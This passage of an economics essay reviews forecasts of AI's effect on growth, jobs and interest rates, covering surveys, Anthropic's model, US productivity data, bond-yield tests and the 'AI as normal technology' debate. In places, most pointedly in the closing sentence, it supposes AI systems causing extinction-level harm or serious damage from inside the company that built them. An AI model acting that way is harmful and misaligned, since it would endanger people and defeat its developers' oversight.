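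Narrow progress could still turn into broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system built to improve benchmark scores that discovers how to learn from very little data, an ability that would be useful in almost any job. A software explosion of that kind could bring forward the point when machines can do most human work, perhaps by many years. How fast the economy grew after that would still depend on how quickly it could build robots, power stations and factories.

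## What economists and AI specialists forecast

The growth models show what follows from their assumptions, but most of the economists who built them don't estimate how likely those assumptions are. Surveys ask forecasters for such estimates. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts for the American economy in 2030 and 2050 from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 at AI companies and 25 in policy research), 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

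Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts invited finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, and two came from the survey's list of famous names. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference. But weighting can't correct for an unusual interest in AI, and people willing to spend eight hours on the subject may well have one.

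### Three scenarios for AI in 2030

Respondents first judged how capable AI would be by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
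- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counts toward a scenario only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people are today, and the scenarios don't specify how widely firms use AI. On average, economists gave a 39 percent probability to slow progress, 47 percent to moderate progress and 14 percent to rapid progress. Superforecasters were a little more sceptical (45, 42 and 13 percent) and the public a little less (41, 41 and 18 percent). AI specialists also considered the rapid scenario the least likely.

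The table shows median forecasts of annual GDP growth. The typical respondent saw a 10 percent chance of growth below the range in the last column and a 10 percent chance of growth above it.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
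| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

The second column covers 2025 to 2029, but the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, so most of that growth would happen before the most capable AI existed. The last column is a better test, because by then firms would have had 15 years or more to use it. Even so, the median economist expects growth of 3.5 percent a year, less than the 4.1 percent the United States averaged between 1951 and 1973. Like Moll and Imas, most of these economists evidently expect limited gains even from very capable AI. Their most common reason was that new technologies take decades to spread, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips, and some worried that social unrest or existential risk could lower output in the rapid scenario.

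The survey also asked about labour force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, which stood at 62.6 percent in January 2025. The median economist expects it to fall to 61 percent in 2030 and 58.3 percent in 2050, or to 55 percent in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports a range of 45.5 to 61 percent for that rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the decline in the rapid scenario, or about 10 million jobs, to AI and the rest mainly to demographic change.

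They also tried to find out why forecasters disagree. The survey suggests that economists disagree more about the economics than about how fast AI will improve. About 84 percent of the variation in their growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029 comes from individual forecasters being unsure. Another 16 percent comes from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about which scenario will happen. The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), which compiled published forecasts and found that people disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about the economics.

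This is weaker evidence against Cunningham than it appears. If economists expect rapid progress to add only about a percentage point to growth, even a large change in the probability they give it has little effect on their overall forecast. The calculation was therefore almost certain to attribute little of the disagreement to capability. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit on capability. One economist may have imagined machines that barely meet the definition while another imagined machines far more capable than any person, and the calculation would count that difference as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it had little effect.

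### The Anthropic Institute's model

In the Anthropic Institute paper of September 2026, Korinek and colleagues calculate a growth rate from assumptions about AI and the job market, rather than asking people to forecast one. Anthropic has a stake in the subject because it makes Claude, and Korinek heads its transformative AI economic studies, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). Outside economists including Acemoglu, Moll and Restrepo commented on a draft, but Anthropic didn't ask them to endorse the conclusions.

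In the model, AI directly affects only cognitive jobs, which include management, the professions, sales and office work. About 62 percent of workers hold these jobs. The rest, such as electricians and cleaners, are not directly exposed because the model leaves out advances in robotics. The first five rows of the table are assumptions, and the others are results.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
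|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work in those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is in use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
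| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Much of the result comes from a multiplication like Acemoglu's. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks and does 60 percent of the work in them. The productivity gain is 0.8 in logarithms, and labour starts with 60 percent of income. Multiplying these four numbers gives 14 percent, close to the 13.4 percent rise in TFP in the full model.

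But more than half of the extra GDP comes from investment. AI raises the return on capital, so firms build more of it, and by 2030 the capital stock is 56 percent larger than without AI. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of capital supply, which measures how strongly the capital stock responds to a higher return, at 3. With an elasticity of 1, extreme AI raises GDP by 21 percent instead of 32 percent, and the average wage is 9 percent lower than without AI instead of 10 percent higher. They lean towards a high value because much of the capital that does automated cognitive work is computing equipment, which companies finance on a world market and build in a year or two.

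In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as without AI, so nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Cognitive workers lose heavily, and 18 percent of them are unemployed. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would make up their loss, but no government has attempted one that large in response to a new technology.

The economists in the Karger survey instead forecast a slowly rising share of workers in business and analytical jobs and a falling share in skilled trades and industry. They expect the industrial share to shrink most even if AI progresses rapidly. The two studies define their groups differently, but their forecasts still conflict on who would lose work. Some of Anthropic's own reviewers doubted that the jobs most exposed to AI would shrink at all.

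Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that presents the model, lists other criticisms from reviewers. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others felt that the modest one understates effects already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress. In the extreme scenario, the model's stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would be without AI, so the software feedback loop contributes nothing to the 15 percent growth. The model also leaves out recessions, financial crashes and catastrophes. Gizmodo complained that it can't represent everyone dying, which Anthropic's own alignment science lead considers more than 10 percent likely over the next decade.

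### What the public's answers imply

Korinek and colleagues commissioned a poll of 10,980 American adults in August 2026 to see which scenario the public expects. Fifty-two percent expected that by 2030 AI would be able to run a small online business with no employees. Thirty-nine percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, while 40 percent thought it never would be.

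The growth figures from this poll come from a model, not from respondents' own forecasts. The researchers took the 30 percent of respondents who had answered all five groups of questions and ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher in 2030 than without AI and growth of 5.3 percent in the final year, close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, growth ranged from 3 to 10 percent. On its web page, Anthropic reports the GDP gain as 10 percent and adds that around 10 percent of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario.

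When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly for a growth rate, the median answer for 2025 to 2029 was 2.4 percent a year, compared with about 3.7 percent implied by the model's result. People may expect obstacles that the model leaves out, or they may not have thought through what their predictions about AI would mean for the economy.

The same could be true of experts. If AI progress is rapid, the economists in the Karger survey expect generative AI to assist with 24 percent of working hours in 2030, close to the 30 percent of tasks that AI does in Anthropic's extreme scenario. Yet they forecast growth of 3.3 percent a year for 2025 to 2029, while the extreme scenario averages about 8 percent. Assisting with an hour of work is less than taking over a task, so the growth rates needn't match. But the amount of use is similar, so most of the gap must come from how much AI achieves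 when people use it and how fast investment follows.

### Official projections and company leaders

Most official forecasters expect less growth than the economists in the survey. Karger and colleagues compare the economists' forecast of 2.5 percent for 2025 to 2029 with nine other forecasts of American growth, published between September 2025 and March 2026. Eight of them, including those of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), are between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. The ninth, from the White House budget office, is 2.8 percent. The two official forecasts that extend to the late 2040s are 1.3 and 1.6 percent for that period.

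Some differences between the forecasts have causes other than AI. The CBO expects labour force participation to average 62.1 percent in the late 2040s, while the economists expect 58.3 percent in 2050. The economists expect only 59.2 percent even if AI progress is slow, so about three-quarters of the gap would exist with very little displacement by AI.

Forecasts of what AI will add to growth vary much more. The earliest in Cunningham's compendium, both from 2023, are 1.5 points a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from a paper by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the range of published forecasts at 0.1 to 30 points a year over the next decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports two forecasts near the top, 10 to 15 percent from Amodei and 30 percent or more from Aschenbrenner,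 who thinks that rate is possible by the end of this decade.

Amodei also suggested in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. Anthropic's extreme scenario, with 15 percent growth and 12 percent unemployment, roughly matches both of his figures, so the model shows what it would take to reach them. By the paper's estimates, in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of tasks and did a tenth of the work in those tasks, or 1.4 percent of all work. In the extreme scenario, AI would have to do 30 percent of all work by the start of 2030, a twentyfold increase in three and a half years. The starting estimate is cautious, but that would still be extraordinarily fast for any technology to spread.

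### Why the median can mislead

A median forecast doesn't show how large unlikely outcomes could be. The table below uses the economists' average probabilities for the three scenarios. It uses their median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress, but 10 percent a year, the bottom of Amodei's range, for rapid progress. It assumes each rate continues for 20 years.

| AI progress | Probability | Growth per year | Output after 20 years (today = 1) | Gain over 2% growth | Probability × gain |
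|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 2.0% | 1.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 47% | 2.6% | 1.67 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Rapid | 14% | 10% | 6.73 | 5.24 | 0.73 |

The median outcome is growth of 2.6 percent a year, and it would be the same if the rapid scenario in the last row assumed 30 percent growth. But that scenario accounts for 89 percent of the expected gain, and would still account for more than half if its probability were only 2 percent. If the last row used the economists' own figure of 3.5 percent, the scenario's share would fall to 45 percent, still three times its probability.

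This means that the expected gain depends mostly on how likely rapid progress is and how much growth it would bring, not that fast growth is more likely. The survey measures the growth effect poorly. Its headline figures are medians of each respondent's median forecast, so they would not change if the most optimistic quarter of respondents all switched to 30 percent. Karger and colleagues also publish pooled distributions, but they cap them at 10 percent growth, although some forecasts were well above that.

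### How far to trust the forecasters

AI specialists have overestimated how much work machines would soon be able to do. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought AI could already automate 21.5 percent of the tasks people are paid to do, and that the figure would reach 40 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten. Five years later, the task-by-task studies that Acemoglu and his critics use put the share of tasks exposed to AI at about 20 percent, and a task can count as exposed even if AI can't automate it. The forecasts also depended heavily on who was asked. People at the conference devoted to human-level AI expected it sooner and with more certainty than people at the other two.

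Sceptics have made the opposite mistake and underestimated the best systems. Acemoglu admits that models have improved faster than he expected. Expectations were also rising while the Karger survey was under way. A separate expert panel, questioned in February 2026, thought rapid progress more likely than the survey's respondents did, but made similar economic forecasts. Anthropic has since reported a steep rise in the share of its research that AI does with little supervision, so the survey's probabilities for AI progress may already be too low.

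Nobody has a track record on the most important question, how growth will change once machines can do most work. Superforecasters earned their title mainly on geopolitical questions. Official forecasters have done well by assuming growth of about 2 percent, but that only shows they can forecast an economy that doesn't change much. The survey may also have encouraged caution by displaying historical data prominently next to each question. Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have relied on that data too heavily.

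Company leaders know more than outsiders about unreleased systems, but they also have products to sell and investors to persuade. Their forecasts are much higher than those of the survey's AI specialists, half of whom work at AI companies. Even if AI progress is rapid, the median specialist expects growth of 5.3 percent in the late 2040s, roughly half of Amodei's lower figure. A sample of 27 company employees is too small to show what the whole industry believes, but it suggests that the leaders' forecasts are not a consensus among people who build AI. Self-interest doesn't explain every forecast. Anthropic gains little commercially from predicting mass unemployment among the office workers who use its product. Open Philanthropy, which has long treated AI risk as a priority, paid for the Karger survey, and most respondents rejected explosive growth.

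## What economic data and financial markets show so far

AI chatbots have been in wide use since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so economists now have data as well as forecasts. American statistics for 2026 show strong growth and very high spending on data centres, but only faint signs that AI has made workers more productive.

### Output and productivity

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, estimates in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) that GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, up from 2.2 percent in the second. An annual rate assumes that the quarter's pace lasts a whole year, so output rose by about 1.1 percent in those three months. A month earlier, the agency had estimated an annual rate of 3.4 percent. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes the upward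 revision largely to revised software prices. A third estimate is due on 23 December.

That revision of 0.9 percentage points is larger than both Acemoglu's estimate of AI's yearly effect on productivity (0.07 points) and Aghion and Bunel's (0.68 points), so we can't judge from a single quarter's GDP growth which estimate is more accurate.

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better indicator. It rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that it has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. After nearly seven years of faster growth, an hour of work produces about 5 percent more than it would have at the old pace.

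AI can't explain all of this, because the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve think it mostly reflects causes older than generative AI. The IMF is a little more open to an early contribution from AI, according to Gulf News' *IMF says AI could transform economic policy* (2026). The timing supports the Fed researchers' view, because productivity growth slowed while more firms were adopting AI. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives revised growth figures of 3.2 percent for 2024 and 2.3 percent for 2025. Some other cause may have faded and hidden a contribution from AI, but the totals alone are not evidence of that.

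Labour's share of output in the business sector fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Transformative AI would lower this share, but so would the older shift from labour to capital if it continued. That shift also appears in the Stanford tracker.

### Spending on data centres

Much of AI's visible effect on growth so far comes from building data centres, which adds to GDP even if nobody later does useful work with them. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP.

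GDP has risen by much less, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. If an American company imports $10 billion of chips, statisticians add $10 billion to investment and subtract $10 billion for imports, which leaves GDP unchanged. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that in the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

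Furman, an economist and former White House adviser, used the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy to estimate how much the AI boom has raised GDP. He counts only the spending above its 2015–2022 trend, an excess that reached 1.3 percent of GDP, and assumes that 75 percent of it was imported. He estimates that the construction boom had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. The rise in AI share prices, which made shareholders richer and more willing to spend, brought the total to about 0.6 percent. If the construction and share-price booms both ended, growth in the following year would be about half a percentage point lower in the model.

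Other estimates look higher. The consultancy Capital Economics, quoted in CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026), estimates that AI investment added 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025, and the IMF estimates 0.5 points. These are yearly rates, whereas Furman's 0.3 percent is the total change in the level of GDP since mid-2024. His model also allows for the Federal Reserve's response. With the economy already at full employment, extra demand leads to higher interest rates, which discourage housebuilding and other investment.

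Furman's simulation deliberately leaves out any productivity gain from AI. He thinks such gains are beginning to appear, but describes the signs as debatable and not large.

### What firms report

The Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they use AI. About 18 percent did at the end of 2025, and over 20 percent expected to use it in the first half of 2026, according to Gowder's summary of a Federal Reserve analysis of the survey. The survey changed its method in late 2025, so earlier figures aren't directly comparable.

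*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond, finds that AI use is already widespread but shallow. Executives believe AI has made their firms more productive and expect larger gains, especially in finance and highly skilled services, but the measured gains are smaller than the ones they perceive. Executives may be overestimating the gains, or the gains may take time to appear in their firms' accounts.

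Most of the gains in that survey come from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. Acemoglu's formula counts only cost savings on existing tasks, so if this pattern holds, his estimate could be too low even if all his inputs are correct.

In software, a large gain on one task can lead to a much smaller gain in finished products. Anthropic's engineers, for example, estimate that their productivity has risen much less than the amount of code they merge. Suppose writing code takes a third of the time needed to produce a piece of software, and AI makes it five times as fast. The whole project then takes 73 percent as long as before, so the team can produce only 36 percent more. Deciding what to build, testing it and persuading customers to use it still take as long as they did before.

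American corporate profits rose at an annual rate of $206 billion in the third quarter, after a rise of $384 billion in the second, but these totals cover every industry, so they are of little use so far in measuring AI's effect. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS News that the major AI companies would need about $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s to justify the present level of AI investment, which he considers very unlikely. If he is right, some of today's investment will prove to be a mistake, although customers might still benefit from cheap computing power.

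### Young workers

If AI replaces junior staff first, young office workers should be among the first to lose work. Carollo and colleagues see evidence of some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, but they judge the effects across the whole labour market to be small and mixed.

Weak hiring across the economy could also explain why young people are struggling to find work. Reuters describes a labour market with historically low layoffs and only moderate hiring. These conditions favour people who already have jobs over those looking for their first one, even if no employer uses AI. Comparing young people in AI-exposed jobs with those in other jobs helps separate the two causes, since a general hiring slump should affect both groups. But the separation is incomplete, because software and other exposed industries may also react more strongly to higher interest rates.

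Industry data also give a contrary result. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* finds in its main model that AI saves inputs, raises productivity, and is associated with a shift towards younger and relatively less educated workers. The results are less robust if the model uses a different date for when AI became widespread. An industry could hire more young people overall while cutting junior office jobs, so this finding and the Fed researchers' could both be right.

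### Gains that the statistics could miss

Small measured effects don't prove that AI is doing little. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a "productivity J-curve", in which a major new technology first makes productivity look worse than it is and later better. Firms have to retrain staff, reorganise their data and redesign their work before the technology pays off. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work but mostly don't count the result as output.

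Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year, and it moves five of them to redesigning its work around AI. Measured output falls from 100 to 95. When the redesign is finished, the five return and everyone is 8 percent more productive, so output rises to 108. Measured productivity falls by 5 percent and then rises by almost 14 percent, though the true improvement is 8 percent.

The J-curve can hide growth only to the extent that this uncounted investment increases. Hiding one percentage point of American growth for a year would require the investment to rise by about $320 billion from the year before. Hiding a point a year for three years would require an increase of nearly $1 trillion, more than all the spending on data centres. That seems implausible while most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The J-curve could hide a few tenths of a point, which would matter in the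 dispute between Acemoglu and Aghion, but it could hardly hide the much faster growth that transformative AI would bring.

GDP also excludes part of what consumers gain. If someone would pay $100 a month for a chatbot that costs $20, GDP includes only the $20. If 100 million Americans were in this position, the excluded benefit would be $96 billion a year, or 0.3 percent of GDP. GDP can even fall when people gain, for example when a free answer from a chatbot replaces a $300 visit to a lawyer.

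Price adjustments can also distort measured output. Statisticians divide spending by a price index to estimate how much people really bought. Software prices have risen recently, and Carollo and colleagues think this may partly reflect added AI features. If statisticians treat a better product as only a more expensive one, they underestimate real output. The software revision in November showed how much such judgements can change GDP. But statisticians also missed many of the benefits of earlier inventions, so these errors can hide an acceleration in growth only if statisticians are missing more than they used to.

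### The interest-rate test

Bond prices depend on what investors expect over the next 10 to 30 years, so they could reflect transformative AI long before it appears in GDP. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) propose using real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation, to test what markets expect.

People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. People who expect to die have little reason to save either. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract lenders. The Ramsey rule, a standard result in economics, puts this into a formula:

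r = ρ + δ + γ · g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly probability of extinction, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much benefit from another dollar.

If ρ is 0.5 percent and γ is 1, growth of 2 percent with no risk of extinction gives a real interest rate of 2.5 percent. Growth of 30 percent with no risk of extinction gives a rate of 30.5 percent. Growth of 2 percent with a 5 percent chance of extinction each year gives a rate of 7.5 percent.

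Chow and colleagues support the link with data from inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real yields have tended to precede faster growth. A bond's yield is the yearly return to a buyer who holds it until it matures. They get similar results from surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. The long-run bond evidence is limited because their American data run only from 1999 to 2022. A comparison of yields with growth over the next 20 years can therefore use only four starting years, and those 20-year periods overlap almost completely.

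Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted in their original post on this idea that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Rates have since risen, but in 2025 the yield on 30-year inflation-protected US Treasury bonds was only about 2.5 percent, which is consistent with ordinary growth under the rule.

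The table uses the same values of ρ and γ to show the yield on a 30-year bond when investors think explosive growth or extinction is possible but not certain. Explosive growth here means 15 years of growth at 2 percent followed by 15 years at 30 percent.

| Probability investors give to the outcome | 30-year real yield, explosive growth | 30-year real yield, extinction within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
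| 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 25% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 9.9% | 10.7% |

The yield rises slowly at first because a bond's price is an average over possible futures. A 10 percent chance that the repayment will be nearly worthless takes only about 10 percent off the price, which adds less than 0.4 percentage points to the yield of a 30-year bond. Nobody knows ρ and γ accurately enough to detect a difference that small.

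A yield of 2.5 percent is therefore evidence that investors put the chance of explosive growth or extinction within 30 years below 50 percent. It gives almost no indication of whether they put it at zero or 10 percent. Karnofsky thought a 10 percent chance of transformative AI was enough to make AI risk a major priority, so low interest rates don't weaken his argument.

Shorter-term bonds are more sensitive to near-term risks. If investors agreed with Anthropic's alignment science lead that there was a 10 percent chance of everyone dying within ten years, ten-year real yields would be about 1.1 percentage points higher than otherwise.

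### Bond yields around AI releases

Many things besides AI affect interest rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised 2026) tries to isolate AI's effect by measuring how US bond yields changed around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025.

Yields fell around model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted about six weeks after the release. It began before the release date, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models. To check whether chance could explain the result, Andrews and Farboodi compared the declines with yield changes around randomly chosen dates in the same year. The declines were statistically significant at many maturities, and no three releases accounted for the pattern.

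They also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell mostly around the releases that moved the date earlier. Under the Ramsey rule, news of faster progress should have raised yields if investors expected it to bring faster growth or a greater risk of extinction.

A simple version of the rule with γ set at 2 implies that the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. It is hard to believe that these changes are lasting. Thirty such releases would have cut expected growth by about 1.5 points, most of the long-run American rate, and yields by about 3 points. But long-term Treasury yields were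 higher at the end of 2025 than in November 2022, so either the effect fades or other news outweighed it.

The 2025 version of the study relied on that explanation, but the July 2026 version gives several others. AI gains may go mainly to wealthy shareholders, who save much of what they receive and put some of it into safe bonds. Households that don't own AI shares may expect to become poorer. Or AI may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

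Björkegren finds in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fall around the release of closed models, which only their developers control, but rise around the release of open ones, which anyone can download and run. This would fit the idea that open models spread the gains from AI more widely than closed ones. It could also fit a fear that open models are more dangerous, since under the Ramsey rule both faster expected growth and a higher risk of extinction raise interest rates. The event study is therefore good evidence that bond investors respond to AI news, but poor evidence of what they expect from AI.

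### How the test could mislead

Low interest rates would be uninformative if bond investors had not thought about transformative AI. Share prices show that many investors have thought about AI profits. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in American share values since ChatGPT's release. But a company can make large profits without speeding up the economy. Chow and colleagues point out that faster growth could lower share prices by raising interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today.

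Investors who think bonds are overpriced normally bet against them, which pushes prices down. If 30-year real yields rose from 2.5 to 4.8 percent, a bond that pays everything at the end of its term would lose about half its value, and anyone who had bet against it could make a large profit. But the bet could lose money for years before other investors changed their minds, and few funds can wait that long. If yields rose only when transformative AI arrived, the profit would come too late to matter, because investors would be dead or already very rich.

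The test also depends on who gets richer. If most of the gains from AI go to a few owners, the people who set bond prices may expect ordinary incomes, and real yields could stay low even if the economy grew rapidly. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) adds that economic growth "is not really one thing". Having more of the same goods makes an extra dollar less useful, but new goods can make it more useful. For example, someone who expects a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 20 years has a strong reason to save.

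Yields could also rise without anyone expecting a transformation. Technology companies have borrowed huge sums for AI over the past year, according to Reuters' *US economy expands 3.4% in Q3 as consumer spending, AI investment rise*, and they compete with other borrowers for savings. Other private investment has fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 percent of GDP since 2023–24, which offsets roughly half of the extra spending on data centres. If the building boom continues, long-term real yields could rise by a percentage point or more, which could be mistaken for a forecast of explosive growth even if the rise came only from paying for data centres.

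## Whether economic growth is the right measure of AI's impact

Economists know how to measure output, wages and interest rates, so they tend to describe AI's impact in those terms. Some AI researchers think this overlooks the main danger. An AI system could help cause a catastrophe without first making anyone richer, and economists would see no warning in the growth figures.

### The economists' statement of July 2026

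On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence statement. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signatories think AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, which could transform the economy more, and far faster, than the Industrial Revolution did. They name job losses as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people.

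The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare for AI's* lists Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke among the laureates who signed. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, according to Lichtenberg. Two days later the list had nearly 2,000 names. Acemoglu, who forecasts low growth, could sign because the text describes only what AI "may" and "could" do. He wants companies to stop pursuing machines that displace people from meaningful work. The signatures therefore show wide support for preparing, but not a consensus that growth will explode.

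The statement contains no specific policies or probabilities, and it doesn't mention extinction, weapons or loss of control over AI, although "guardrails" could cover all three. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes the broad agreement to a text that the organisers kept "tight and vague". Yoshua Bengio, who has also written about an intelligence explosion, signed the statement. His accompanying comment, in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), is about market forces that could leave most citizens behind. The omissions are weak evidence of what the signatories privately believe, since a text meant to unite Krugman with the conservative historian Niall Ferguson had to leave out a lot.

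John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objects that policymakers can't sensibly steer a technology before they understand it. He is glad that nobody steered the steam engine, and he blames those who steered nuclear power for destroying it. His objection is a better argument against early regulation than against early research, and the statement calls for both. Korinek answers that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

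Framing AI's impact in economic terms has advantages. Governments can already respond to job losses with taxes, benefits and training schemes, and people who disagree completely about extinction risk can still work together on these policies. Forecasts of output and employment can also be checked against what happens, which holds forecasters accountable.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that the economic history of earlier technologies is a good guide to AI's dangers as well. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still "normal", and reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", responds in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The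 group expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and to become so capable that comparisons with earlier technologies stop being useful.

The two sides first disagree about how fast AI will spread. In slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products on it, and adopting those products. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 ways in which organisations use predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as who gets insurance, and found mostly decades-old statistical techniques. Caution is a major reason newer methods have not replaced them. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of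 working hours. If AI made each of those hours 25 percent more productive, labour productivity would rise by less than 1 percent.

The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users set the pace, not the most careful ones. It cites surveys in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their hospitals, and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. These surveys count anyone who uses AI at all, so they don't refute the point about working hours. But in the group's scenario, the only adopters that really matter are the AI companies, governments and armed forces. The evidence from 2026 favours the group on this point, because the AI companies report using AI far more heavily than most other firms.

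Narayanan and Kapoor also expect learning to be slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took two decades because they had to practise on real roads. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so future AI might need far less practice too. But this comparison leaves out the roughly sixteen years of seeing and moving that teenagers have behind them when they start. Even a system that learned from very little data would still have to wait for a drug trial to finish.

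A more important disagreement is about whether harm begins when AI systems are developed or when they are deployed. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if AI research speeds up without limit, because benefits and harms come mainly from deploying systems rather than developing them. If a system could do serious damage from inside the company that built it, slow adoption by hospitals and insurers would offer little protection.

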